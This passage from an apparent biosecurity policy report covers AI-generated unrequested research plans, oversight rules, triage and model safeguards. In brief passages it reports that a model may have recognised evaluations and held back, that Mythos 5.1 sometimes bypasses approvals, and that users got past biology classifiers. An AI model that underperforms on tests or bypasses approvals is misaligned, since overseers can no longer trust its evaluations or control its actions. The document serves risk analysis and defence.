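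Success is also scored differently in the two studies. Each correct test answer counts on its own, while an error early in a laboratory procedure can spoil every later step. This explains why so few people finished the core tasks, but not why the model group did no better. If models had made every step much more reliable, the gains would have multiplied from one step to the next.

One task in the computer study, a long design exercise in virology, is especially relevant to research plans. Every participant received the published paper on which the task was based. Novices with only the internet scored 58.2% and those with models 53.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The investigators think that supplying the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result needs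 repeating. If it holds, much of a model's help to a novice is in showing where to look, and an unrequested plan can do that too.

Novices were also poor judges of their own answers. When those with models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the internet group. Someone this overconfident may start on a faulty plan without checking it, and may keep going after it fails.

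### Models with laboratories attached

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs automated laboratories, connected GPT-5 to one of them. They reported running about 36,000 experiments and cutting the cost of producing a protein by 40%. This kind of problem suits a model because the laboratory can measure the result after each round and a bad guess matters little. The model was also improving an established process in a laboratory that people had already built and stocked, which is much easier than getting an untried plan to work.

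Protein design shows more clearly how often an idea that looks good on a computer works in practice. The usual task is to design a *binder*, a small protein that attaches to a chosen target. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body, but a binder must pass many other tests before it is useful.

OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes GPT-4b micro, a specialised model that the company trained mostly on protein sequences. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences used the model to redesign proteins that return adult cells to a more flexible state. In laboratory tests, markers of that change were more than 50 times higher with the redesigned proteins than with the natural ones.

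A year later, in November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins too. The report described new protein shapes that GPT-6.2 had produced with "only reasoning and code". According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), OpenAI's research partner Onava tested 322 candidates against five medical targets, and 35 (10.9%) bound.

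Anthropic had published a similar study in August, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), which reports that Claude's designs bound in 354 of 1,320 cases (27%). The two companies divided the work differently between people, general-purpose models and specialised tools.

| Part of the work | OpenAI's five-target test | Anthropic's study |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target proteins | People | People |
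| Choosing where to attach | People | Claude |
| Designing the shape | GPT-6.2, by writing code | Specialised tools that Claude selected and ran |
| Writing the protein sequence | A specialised tool | Specialised tools that Claude selected and ran |
| Choosing what to test | Specialised tools helped | Claude, using specialised scoring tools |
| Making and testing the proteins | Onava | Two contract laboratories |
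| Designs that bound | 35 of 322 (10.9%) | 354 of 1,320 (27%) |

The studies used different targets, tools and definitions of binding, so the higher rate does not show that Claude is the better designer. OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design tool, reported higher success rates than GPT-6.2 achieved. It adds that such rates depend on how strictly people filter the designs before testing.

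Anthropic also gave Claude a prompt of about 16,000 words that explained how an expert runs a design project, which tools to use and how to select candidates. About a third of it was scientific guidance, and the rest covered practical matters, including budgets, supervision and checking. Anthropic revised the practical sections over several trial runs until Claude could work reliably for a day or two. Each project had a computing budget of $10,000 to $50,000. Claude made the design decisions without human help, but it was following a well-tested plan that people had written.

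GPT-6.2 did much better when it started from something that already worked. When it redesigned the target-binding parts of six small antibodies, 70% of the new versions showed binding, compared with only 13.1% of the sequences it wrote for three entirely new shapes. This fits the earlier point that unoriginal plans may be more likely to work.

Some scientists suspect that the models are partly repeating proteins from their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. OpenAI points to a new shape for which the model wrote two sequences. The sequences differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. This is some evidence against simple copying, but it is one example from the company's own preprint, which other scientists have not yet reviewed. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research,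 said that specialised systems are still needed for key stages.

Even among the designs that Claude ranked first for their target, only 49% bound. A laboratory can make up for this by testing many candidates. If each design had an independent 10.9% chance of working, testing 20 would give about a 90% chance of finding at least one that worked. In reality, success depended heavily on the target. More than half of OpenAI's binders were for one of the five targets, and another target had only one binder.

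A laboratory can order hundreds of proteins at once and measure them all in the same way, but each biomedical research plan may need its own materials, equipment and weeks of work. An unreliable source of plans is therefore most useful to people who have the resources for many attempts and can recognise a partial success.

### What developers conclude about their models

Developers have to decide how dangerous a model is before anyone can run a long laboratory trial with it. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can in effect replace the expert talent whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not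 CB-2.

The CB-1 judgement can be consistent with the laboratory trial, in which novices with models did no better at the core tasks, because the trial used models from mid-2025 and the interval around its estimate leaves room for a real benefit. The two also draw on different evidence, since the CB-1 evaluation in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Mythos 5 includes the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures answers rather than laboratory results. Acting on such evidence is still reasonable, because wrongly treating a dangerous model as safe could do far more harm than wrongly treating a safe one as dangerous.

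The CB-2 judgement is harder to compare over time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel weapons, and a model might reach one version of the threshold but not the other. A statement that a model has "not reached" the threshold is therefore useful only alongside the wording that applied at the time.

Anthropic has since released a newer pair of models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) says that both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A judgement about that model's underlying ability therefore does not describe what an ordinary user can get from Fable.

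*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the November 2026 system card, reports that OpenAI rates both models High for biological and chemical capabilities, one level below Critical. The company has begun preparing for a model that crosses the Critical threshold in biology.

The tests behind that rating gave mixed results on whether the new models have improved. OpenAI's own biology tests showed slight declines at the High level and a small net gain at the Critical level. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. Two leading experts considered Astra weak overall at thinking up threats. The commentary suggests that Astra recognised the tests and held back. That is possible, since OpenAI reports that this version shows more signs of detecting evaluations than its predecessor, but the results could also differ because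 the tests used different tasks.

The experts' low opinion of Astra's threat ideas is as relevant to unrequested plans as its knowledge scores are. A model can answer a virologist's questions very well and still have poor ideas about what to try. A model that answers those questions poorly but has good ideas could still help someone who already has the skills to carry them out.

### What novices and specialists gain from an unrequested plan

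All these trials, like the earlier ones on attack planning, began by giving people or models a goal. An unrequested plan may supply both the goal and the method, so its value depends on whether the reader notices it, wants to pursue it and can make it work.

A plan could teach a novice a great deal and still not enable them to achieve much. It may name an approach the novice would never have found, along with the terms needed to search for more. The design exercise in the computer study suggests that this kind of direction can be as useful as a model's continuing help. But novices are the least able to spot a wrong material or quantity. The laboratory evidence from 2025 suggests that most novices who tried a difficult plan would stop partway through. Even a partial attempt can cause an accident if it involves hazardous material.

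A specialist reading a plan in their own field will often recognise the idea and know several reasons why it might fail, so the plan may save them only a few hours. It could help them much more if it combines their field with a neighbouring one, because they have the manual skill and equipment but may never have thought of the combination. They can also correct isolated errors that would defeat a novice.

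Specialists may therefore be more important to study than novices, although most uplift trials focus on novices. Specialists are also more likely to recognise that a plan is hazardous and stop, so greater ability does not necessarily mean greater risk. No published trial has measured how far this caution offsets their greater ability.

A suitable study would randomize which participants are shown an experiment they didn't ask about. Evaluators could invite novices and trained biologists to a laboratory for an ordinary task, such as comparing two ways of staining onion cells, and give them free time and materials afterwards. Everyone would receive a model's answer about the staining. For a randomly chosen third, the answer would also include a complete plan for a different experiment that is harmless but difficult. For another third, it would include only a one-sentence idea for that experiment,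 without the method. The rest would see neither.

The evaluators would count how many people in each group noticed the idea, tried the experiment and completed it. If the full plan and the single sentence led to similar success, the plan's main contribution would be the idea. If many people tried but only those with the full plan succeeded, the method would matter more. Running the comparison separately for novices and specialists would show whether the plan helps them differently. Participants would have to agree beforehand to a study that withholds part of its purpose, and the evaluators would have to explain the full purpose afterwards.

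Such a study would need many people if it counted only complete successes. Suppose that 5% of novices would complete the experiment with the idea alone and 10% with the full plan. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, the number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 7.84 × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90] / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

A trial with three versions of the answer and two kinds of participant would need nearly 2,600 people, about 17 times as many as the laboratory trial had. Recording how far each person got, as Hong and colleagues did, would provide more information from a smaller group. It would also identify people who came close to succeeding and might have finished with more time.

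The harmless experiment would have to resemble hazardous work in its length, manual difficulty and need for troubleshooting. It could then show how much an unrequested plan helps someone who has decided to act on it, but not how many people would pursue a hazardous idea, because curiosity about onion cells is weak evidence of willingness to cause harm.

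## Which biosecurity review applies, and how to triage plans

Someone has to decide who may keep, share or try out a hazardous plan. Research institutions already have committees, forms and penalties for dangerous biology, but an AI-written plan may never reach those committees.

The United States has no single law governing biosecurity oversight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, the Federal Select Agent Program has enforceable legal penalties but covers only certain agents and toxins. Other oversight combines federal law, guidance and self-governance, and much of it works through conditions on research grants.

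### How American oversight works

The policy that the United States Government (2024) issued in May divided risky research into two categories. The stricter category covered work likely to produce or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. A funding agency could approve research in either category if the potential benefits justified the risks. For the stricter category, reviewers also had to find that no safer method would answer the question equally well and that the work was ethically justifiable.

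That policy took effect on 6 May 2025. That month, an executive order directed the White House science office to revise or replace it, and the replacement followed on 20 July 2026. The U.S. government no longer funds what it calls *dangerous gain-of-function research*. The term covers work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or substantially risks one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful or easier to spread, if the work could also have significant negative consequences for society. Work that might meet this definition needs a special review.

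Suppose a university microbiologist wants a federal grant. She must first decide whether her proposal could meet the definition, and confirm her answer in writing. If it could, she and a university committee of at least five specialists analyse the risks and benefits before she applies. A designated university official certifies the application. If the agency is interested, she and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous, and the agency sends both to a single independent national board. The board should make a recommendation within 90 days. The agency then decides whether to fund the work, fund it on condition that she changes the experiments, or reject it.

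If the work turns out after the award to meet the definition, she must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise and report such work, she and the university can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years. The board may also audit up to 25% of the statements in which scientists declared that their proposals raised no concern.

The test for "potential" is whether scientists in the field would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count. The test suits a proposal from a competent scientist, but it is harder to apply to an AI-written plan with one fatal error, because the plan is very unlikely to work as written but a specialist might correct the error in a minute.

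Much of this system isn't running yet. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), agencies had 90 days to set up the board and 120 days to publish guidance, and projects already flagged would stay paused until NIH had set its own requirements. The 120 days ended on 17 November 2026. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, includes no such guidance from NIH.

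### An AI-written plan under these rules

Suppose a hay-fever researcher at an American university asks a chatbot to shorten an abstract, and it also writes a research plan that a biosecurity specialist would consider hazardous. If she copies the plan into a grant application, the whole procedure applies. If she leaves it in the chat or emails it to a colleague, probably none of it does, because nobody has proposed research with a biological agent. Posting the plan publicly might be different, because under the policy institutions should avoid releasing information that compromises national security or the safety of life-science research.

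The policy has a separate clause for purely computational research, including the design of new agents. Such research is "not prohibited" unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. A proposal to make or modify a dangerous agent is covered even if the idea came from a computer. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes this as an attempt to draw a clear line between high-risk research and purely technical studies. The line is not entirely clear, because institutions with federal life-science funding must check all their life-science research against the definitions, and the policy's definition of life sciences includes bioinformatics. A computational project may therefore need checking even though the policy does not prohibit it. The 2024 policy went further by encouraging institutions to review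 computational models that could directly enable someone to design a dangerous agent, but that advice was voluntary and concerned the models rather than the plans they write.

A text with no experiment attached is mostly outside the rules. The policy's definition of significant negative consequences includes information hazards, and applicants must consider "informational" risks. But these provisions apply to research already under assessment, and a dangerous paragraph alone does not start an assessment. Biosafety rules don't cover such text either. NIH (2026) has proposed extending its rules to a wider range of biological hazards, but the draft still covers biomedical research "in laboratory settings" at institutions that NIH supports. Export controls are a partial exception because they can apply to technical information sent abroad, though they generally exempt what is already published.

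Privately funded work is only partly covered. A university with federal life-science money must look for dangerous projects funded by other sources and report them each year. An organisation with no such money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though ignoring them may count against it if it later seeks federal funds. An AI company without federal life-science grants therefore has no obligation to follow them. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the 2025 executive order called for a strategy on research without federal funding within 180 days. Fourteen months after the order, the new policy still left the question to a working group and stated that stopping all such research would need legislation.

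The policy also assigns nobody to review a plan that has no human author. It defines a principal investigator as a person who seeks or receives federal research money, so an AI model cannot be one. The Congressional Research Service mentions suggestions that "AI scientists" could generate ideas and experiments beyond their explicit tasking. If a scientist adopts such a plan, she takes on the duties of an investigator. But NIH does not consider applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicant's original ideas, and submitting one can lead to a misconduct inquiry or the loss of a grant. The NIH rule has other purposes, but it gives her a reason to hide that a model wrote the plan, which a biosecurity reviewer would want to know.

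### British, European and international rules

British funding rules come closer to addressing this problem. UKRI, Britain's national research funder, last updated its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* in June 2026. The statement's examples of research that could be misused include "AI-driven experimental design without human intervention" in work on pathogens or toxins, and unrestricted access to computational tools that may enable such research. A funded project in which an agent plans experiments of this kind would therefore need a risk assessment before any laboratory work.

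UKRI expects applicants to identify the risks and consider safer methods first. Reviewers can raise concerns, and UKRI can then ask for more expert advice, require a formal risk assessment or attach conditions to the grant. UKRI promises that declaring a misuse risk will not prejudice the funding decision. This rule is worth copying for AI-written plans, because people will report an unexpected plan more readily if the report cannot count against them.

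The UKRI statement applies only to work that UKRI funds. Most of the British laws it lists cover pathogens, toxins, modified organisms and weapons rather than text. A private user in Britain who received a hazardous plan would have no research committee to send it to.

The World Health Organization's 2022 framework on the responsible use of the life sciences is voluntary guidance for governments and institutions. The WHO definition of dual-use research of concern, which UKRI also uses, covers everything "from information to specific products". A written plan could therefore qualify, but the definition does not require anyone to review it. In its 2021 guidance note on misuse, the European Commission also recognises that research can generate knowledge someone might misuse. The note is for researchers seeking EU grants, so, like the other funding rules, it does not cover a plan that an AI model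 writes in an ordinary chat.

### Who would be responsible

Only the user can decide to act on the plan, so the user is responsible for any experiment. It is less reasonable to hold the user responsible for recognising the hazard, since the hay-fever researcher never asked for the plan.

Her university has a committee that could assess the plan, but the committee will see it only if she reports it. The university's responsibility is clearer when it runs its own AI agents, because it chooses their goals, their tools and the people who supervise them. It should check the agents' plans whether or not anyone intends to carry them out.

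The developer is in the best position to notice an unrequested plan because it can compare outputs from many users, and it can also change the model. But it has no general duty to do so under US federal law. The Congressional Research Service describes a risk framework that OpenAI adopted for itself in May 2026. It also describes a proposal Anthropic made a month later, which would require developers of the most advanced models to test them, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. Until such a duty exists, a developer can change or abandon its own procedure.

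A reasonable division would make the developer responsible for finding hazardous outputs and stopping the model from repeating them, the institution for plans its staff or agents keep, and the user for anything they do with a plan after learning it is hazardous. Models with public weights are harder to oversee because users can run them on their own computers, where the developer can't see the outputs and only the user or an institution can report them.

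### When review should happen

An advantage of review at the experiment stage is that somebody has already decided to act on the plan. Most plans lead to nothing, so reviewers who wait for a proposal don't have to read private conversations or assess thousands of abandoned ideas. They also know who would do the work and in what laboratory. The Congressional Research Service notes that AI-generated biological designs need physical testing before anyone knows whether they have any practical value.

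Experience with the current US policy shows why scientists fear broader review. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that agencies paused 40 projects in 2025 as potentially dangerous research. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some antibody research also stopped. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the new policy is meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious-disease experts warn that limiting well-regulated research could leave countries less prepared for outbreaks. The US government says it does not intend to impede basic or applied research, or its publication.

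Vague wording makes the delays worse. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long argued for stricter rules, but he told the same Chinese report that this policy could prove either too lax or too strict. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports similar fears among other supporters of regulation. One cause is that the policy prohibits dangerous research outright, but a footnote says reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. Two reasonable reviewers could therefore disagree about whether a proposal is prohibited. Applying such a test to every AI-written text would spread the uncertainty much further.

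But review at the experiment stage works only for people who ask permission. Someone who means harm won't submit a proposal, and an honest user may circulate the plan long before writing one. The influenza dispute showed how little anyone can do once several people have a dangerous text.

Supporters of earlier review want specialists to check a hazardous plan before anyone stores or shares it. UKRI already expects researchers to consider security before they share findings that others could misuse. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), participants discussed how to protect scientific openness while limiting the risks of publishing biology research done entirely on computers. The case for early review is strongest when a plan is complete and unusual, because reviewers can lift a mistaken delay but can't undo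 a mistaken release.

Review before storage is impossible if taken literally, because a chatbot's answer is usually saved in the user's chat history and the developer's records before anyone reads it. Reviewers can only limit further copies. They would also have to decide which texts count as plans, and a rule that covered every suggestion for an experiment would halt ordinary science. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, warn that restricting scientific information faces acute practical and legal difficulties. They recommend narrow measures aimed at the most serious harms, such as pandemics.

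A plan should move down the queue if a published source already sets it out, because restricting another copy achieves little. If the facts are scattered across 30 papers, the plan still saves its reader the work of finding and selecting them. Developers often object, sometimes correctly, that the information is already public, so they should have to produce the source rather than just claim that one exists.

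Review by the developer, with outside experts, can start soonest. The developer can restrict a plan within minutes and fix the model so that the next user doesn't receive the same plan. Pannu and colleagues also want evaluators to assess dangerous biological capabilities before a model's release, while developers can still add protections. For agents, Homeland Security Newswire proposes testing whether a system can recognise, resist and report a dangerous path that emerges from a permissible goal. The agent's own report would be the earliest warning available if it were reliable, but an agent that failed to recognise the danger would not report it.

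A developer that reviews plans itself benefits from finding few problems, and it knows little about its users. When Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had bypassed its biological safeguards, it described them as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm. Their universities could probably have established more quickly whether the work was legitimate. Searching for unrequested plans also intrudes on privacy, because the developer has to scan the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong.

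Even so, developer review is the only one of these approaches that would normally catch an unrequested plan in an ordinary chat. The developer should sort plans first, outside experts should take part in the serious decisions, and existing committees should review any experiment that follows. This reserves the slow procedure for the few cases that need it.

### A triage procedure

Triage sorts plans by urgency so that experts spend their time on the few that matter. It has five stages: containment, screening, expert review, decision and record-keeping.

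To contain the plan, whoever finds it should first stop the agent, if one is still running, and cancel anything it has ordered. They should keep one encrypted copy together with the request, the log and the model version, and restrict access to any other copies. Colleagues should refer to the plan by number. Nobody should paste it into an email, or into another chatbot to ask whether it is dangerous.

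Deciding what to tell the user is harder. A warning may stop a well-meaning user from forwarding the text, but a user with bad intentions would learn from it that the text is worth keeping. Since most alarms will be false, it is usually better to wait for the screening result before warning them. If the user has already shared the plan widely, the warning should come sooner.

Next, a program or a trained reader screens the plans to separate those that might be hazardous from the rest. Lists of dangerous organisms are quick to check, and a match should flag a plan for review, but the lack of a match should never clear it. Pannu and colleagues argue that lists can give a false sense of security and that evaluators should look at what a model enables someone to do. The current US policy has also moved from lists to a judgement of risk.

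A simple keyword screen can flag harmless plans. For example, it might flag a plan to keep a sourdough starter alive longer in the fridge because of words about microbes and improving their survival, though a person would clear that plan in a few seconds.

**Expert review.** Specialists give the remaining plans separate scores for quality, novelty, feasibility and potential harm, under the controlled conditions described earlier. The table lists the features that should change a plan's priority.

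| Feature | Moves the plan up | Moves the plan down |
|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible harm | Could spread far beyond the people first affected | Stays within one laboratory |
| Errors | Few, and easy for a specialist to correct | Many, with no known way to correct them |
| Public sources | Combines scattered findings in a new way | A published source contains the same plan |
| Recipient | Has the skills and equipment but no approved project | Has an approved project and suitable containment |
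| Connection to action | An agent could order materials or run equipment | The plan is only text |
| Copies | Several people have it, or the model keeps writing it | There is one known copy |

The worst plausible harm should count most. If a plan could cause widespread harm, it should go to an expert however poor it looks, because a screener without specialist training may not know which errors would make it fail. The other features then help decide which of these plans to review first.

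### How many plans would reach an expert

Hazardous plans are presumably rare, which greatly affects the workload. Suppose a developer screens 10,000 research plans, 10 of which are hazardous. The screen has a *sensitivity* of 95%, meaning it flags 95% of the hazardous plans, and a *specificity* of 98%, meaning it passes 98% of the harmless ones. All these numbers are invented.

Hazardous plans flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

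Harmless plans flagged: 9,990 × 0.02 = 199.8

The screen flags about 209 plans, of which only 9 or 10 (4.5%) are hazardous, even though it is correct about 98% of the time. An expert who spent half an hour on each flagged plan would need about 105 hours to read them all.

The result depends heavily on the prevalence, the share of plans that are hazardous to begin with.

| Hazardous plans in 10,000 | Flagged | Share of flagged plans that are hazardous | Hazardous plans missed, on average | Hours of review |
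|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 0.5% | 0.05 | 100 |
| 10 | 209 | 4.5% | 0.5 | 105 |
| 100 | 293 | 32% | 5 | 147 |
| 1,000 | 1,130 | 84% | 50 | 565 |

When hazardous plans are rare, reviewers spend nearly all their time on false alarms. An expert who reads 200 harmless plans to find one hazardous plan may start to skim and miss it. When hazardous plans are common, most alarms are real, but the screen also misses more hazardous plans. A developer might see prevalence as high as in the last row if it screened only the outputs of an agent working on pathogens. Even the prevalence in the first row is probably too high for everything that a chatbot writes.

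Improving the specificity saves the most time. If it rose from 98% to 99.5%, the screen would flag about 59 plans in the original example, and review would take 30 hours instead of 105. Raising the sensitivity from 95% to 99% would leave the workload almost unchanged and catch, on average, 0.4 more hazardous plans. The higher sensitivity may still be worthwhile, since missing one hazardous plan could matter more than many hours of review.

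A short human check between the screen and the expert also saves time. Suppose a trained reader spends five minutes on each of the 209 flagged plans, dismisses 90% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the hazardous plans. That takes about 17 hours and leaves 29 plans, which an expert can read in another 15 hours. Total review time falls from 105 hours to 32, but on average one hazardous plan in ten is missed instead of one in 20.

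Half an hour is enough to sort a plan but not to reach a final verdict on it. At that rate, six experts would need about 630 hours in total if each read all 209 flagged plans, and 87 hours if each read only the 29 remaining plans.

These figures also help to answer the objection about delay. If expert review takes a week, about 200 of the 9,990 harmless plans wait that long, and the other 98% do not wait for an expert. With the short check, only about 20 harmless plans wait a week. This is much less disruptive than a 90-day review of every plan, but a week still matters to a scientist working on an outbreak, so urgent medical work needs a faster route. The US policy already provides an expedited review of no more than 30 days for emergencies and national security. An expedited review of a text should be possible in one or two days.

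The procedure would fail if a developer applied it to every chat session. With 10 million sessions and the same specificity, it would produce about 200,000 false alarms. Reading them would take about 100,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 55 people. The developer would first need a quick way to pick out the sessions that contain a research plan.

A screen's sensitivity is also hard to measure. If a screen catches 19 of 20 hazardous test plans, its measured sensitivity is 95%, but the Wilson interval runs from about 76% to 99%, and narrowing it would require more hazardous test plans. Checking a random sample of the plans that the screen passed may not reveal its misses. If it had missed five of the ten hazardous plans, a sample of 500 passed plans would have only about a 23% chance of including any of the five. Planting harmless plans that should trigger the screen is a safer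 check, but it shows only whether the screen is working, not how well it recognises real hazards.

### Decision and record

An outside expert and a responsible person at the developer should decide together, since a developer acting alone could clear its own model too easily. These reviewers can release the plan, release it without certain details, or restrict it to named people. If someone wants to do the experiment, the reviewers should refer the plan to the institution's committee, which can apply the ordinary research rules. They should involve the authorities only when there is evidence of intended harm or immediate danger, and receiving an unrequested plan is not evidence of either.

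If the two reviewers disagree, the plan should stay restricted while a third person decides within a fixed time, such as two weeks. Without a deadline, plans will tend to stay restricted by default, as the paused projects show. A scientist whose legitimate work is affected should be able to appeal and supply context the reviewers lacked, such as an existing approval.

The record for each plan should include the model version, how far the plan went beyond the request, the screening result, the reviewers, the decision and the reasons. It should describe the hazard in general terms and leave out the method, so that the file does not become a collection of dangerous ideas. The developer can then publish yearly totals. The US policy similarly requires the national board to report on its recommendations each year without releasing sensitive details.

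Over time, the totals would replace the invented prevalence with a measured one, at least for the plans the screen catches. They would also show whether a model writes similar plans for unrelated users. A reviewer might dismiss a single case as an accident, but 20 similar cases in a month would mean the developer has to change the model.

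## Safeguards at the model, at access and at DNA synthesis

Triage deals with plans that somebody has already found. Other safeguards can stop a plan before it reaches the user, or stop a reader from carrying it out, but none is reliable alone. RAND's biosecurity strategy of August 2026 therefore combines nine measures that should detect, disrupt or deter an attacker at successive points. According to Hindustan Times, they include access restrictions, screening of the materials an attacker would need, misuse detection, deterrence and response. The strategy's lead author, Steph Guerra, says it focuses on events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic.

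Layered safeguards stop more hazardous projects than a single check, but they help less when the model writes a hazardous plan without being asked. Suppose, for illustration, that checks on the user's request, the model's output and DNA orders each stop 70% of hazardous projects and fail independently. Together they let through 2.7% (0.3³). If the request is harmless, the first check can't detect the hazard, and 9% get through. If the user runs a model with no checks on a private computer, only the DNA check remains, and 30% get through. Real checks also tend to fail together, for example when two of them rely on the same list of known dangers.

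### Checks on what the model writes

The hay-fever researcher asked only for a shorter abstract, so her request would pass any sensible check. A stricter check could block it only by treating hay fever as a dangerous subject. An output classifier is more likely to catch the hazardous text because it screens the model's answer, where that text appears.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the company's classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for restricted biology tasks in requests and harmful content in outputs. Anthropic trains them on examples based on written rules about what to allow. When a classifier flags something, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. This suits unrequested output quite well, since the researcher would still get her abstract. But Opus 5 could also add something she didn't ask for,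 and if the first answer appeared on her screen as the model wrote it, she may have already read part of it.

A classifier of this kind assesses whether text is dangerous, regardless of whether anyone requested it. It may therefore miss a plan whose passages each look ordinary, or one unlike any of its training examples. A second program could compare the answer with the request and flag any research plan outside the task's scope. This would help in the hay-fever case, but not with an agent whose goal is broad enough to cover almost any plan.

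Developers also pay outsiders to look for weaknesses. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI offers $50,000 to vetted applicants who can break its biological safeguards. Such programmes reward people for deliberately defeating a safeguard. A similar reward for finding innocent requests that produce hazardous answers would expose a different weakness.

### The cost to legitimate biology

A classifier that blocks more hazardous text usually blocks more harmless text too. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries, because it wanted to release the model for other uses while it refined the classifier. People who asked about their own lab results or a school topic got answers from a weaker model instead.

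In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules, retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model. The figure comes from the company's own tests. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still "generally" fires on harmful and dual-use content, but it doesn't report how often the classifier misses such content. Without that rate, outsiders can't tell whether the update made the classifier more accurate or only more permissive.

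Fable 5 still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists gained little. Anthropic's examples show why the boundary is hard to draw. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

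Unrequested output adds to this burden, because a scientist whose answer is blocked may not know what triggered the classifier. She may rephrase a good question several times when the problem was a paragraph the model added. Telling her that the model's addition triggered the block, without describing the addition, would save her time and reveal little.

### Scope limits and agents' records

An explicit scope limit is the easiest safeguard to put in place. The operator can instruct the model to answer only the question asked, propose no further experiments, and ask before starting a new line of work.

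However, a model may not always obey the limit. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 is less likely than its predecessor to ignore explicit constraints while pursuing a user's goal, but it can still sometimes bypass approvals. Operators should therefore back up the instruction by restricting what an agent can do. For example, an agent that analyses step counts doesn't need to order materials, and withholding a purchasing account prevents it from doing so.

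The operator can also review the record of an agent's messages, files and tool use. This record shows how a task developed, so it can reveal a plan that the agent assembled over several hours, which an output classifier may miss if it sees only one answer at a time. Another model usually has to read long records first, but Anthropic says its own automated audit gives less visibility into very long tasks and groups of agents, where drift is most likely.

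Review after the event is also too late if the agent has already acted. It is better to require human approval before the agent shares a plan, buys anything or starts equipment. Such approval matters more as models gain access to laboratories. NDTV's *Anthropic Sets Up Biology Lab To Ramp Up Its AI Drug Plans*, a Reuters report, describes a new Anthropic laboratory for physical experiments. One person familiar with it said the company wants Claude to direct robots with limited human intervention, although a spokesperson called human oversight essential.

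Monitoring user accounts adds little here, because an honest user's account shows nothing suspicious. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes misuse cases in which Anthropic acted on signs such as researchers' attempts to conceal their location and the purpose of their work.

### Trusted access

Developers have tried to make blocking less of a hindrance to legitimate research by giving vetted scientists a less restricted model. Anthropic developed its scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, with the US government. Approved life scientists can use Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research. The first participants came from US organisations, and Anthropic planned to admit more scientists and, later, international partners.

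According to an older Anthropic document, staff manually vetted users whose outputs the company's classifiers did not restrict, checking whether the user's organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how well it protected information. Under Anthropic's rules, scientists who apply for free research credits also face a biosecurity assessment. That assessment can cover only the project a scientist describes, so it cannot cover a different project that a model plans without being asked.

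OpenAI's equivalent is GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life-science research. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) requires organisations seeking access to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the models to approved users in a secure environment. The scheme began with US companies in April 2026 and opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

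OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access. Discovery covers everyday work such as reading literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research, which needs a further review, is for frontier biology and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Each tier has its own biological safeguards, and OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research.

These access schemes screen users for bad intentions, which does little to prevent hazardous output that users didn't request. Vetted users may receive more of it than the public does, because they ask about subjects closer to the hazardous ones, give agents long, open-ended tasks, and face fewer filters. In OpenAI's scheme, the organisations with access to the most capable model are subject to lighter monitoring.

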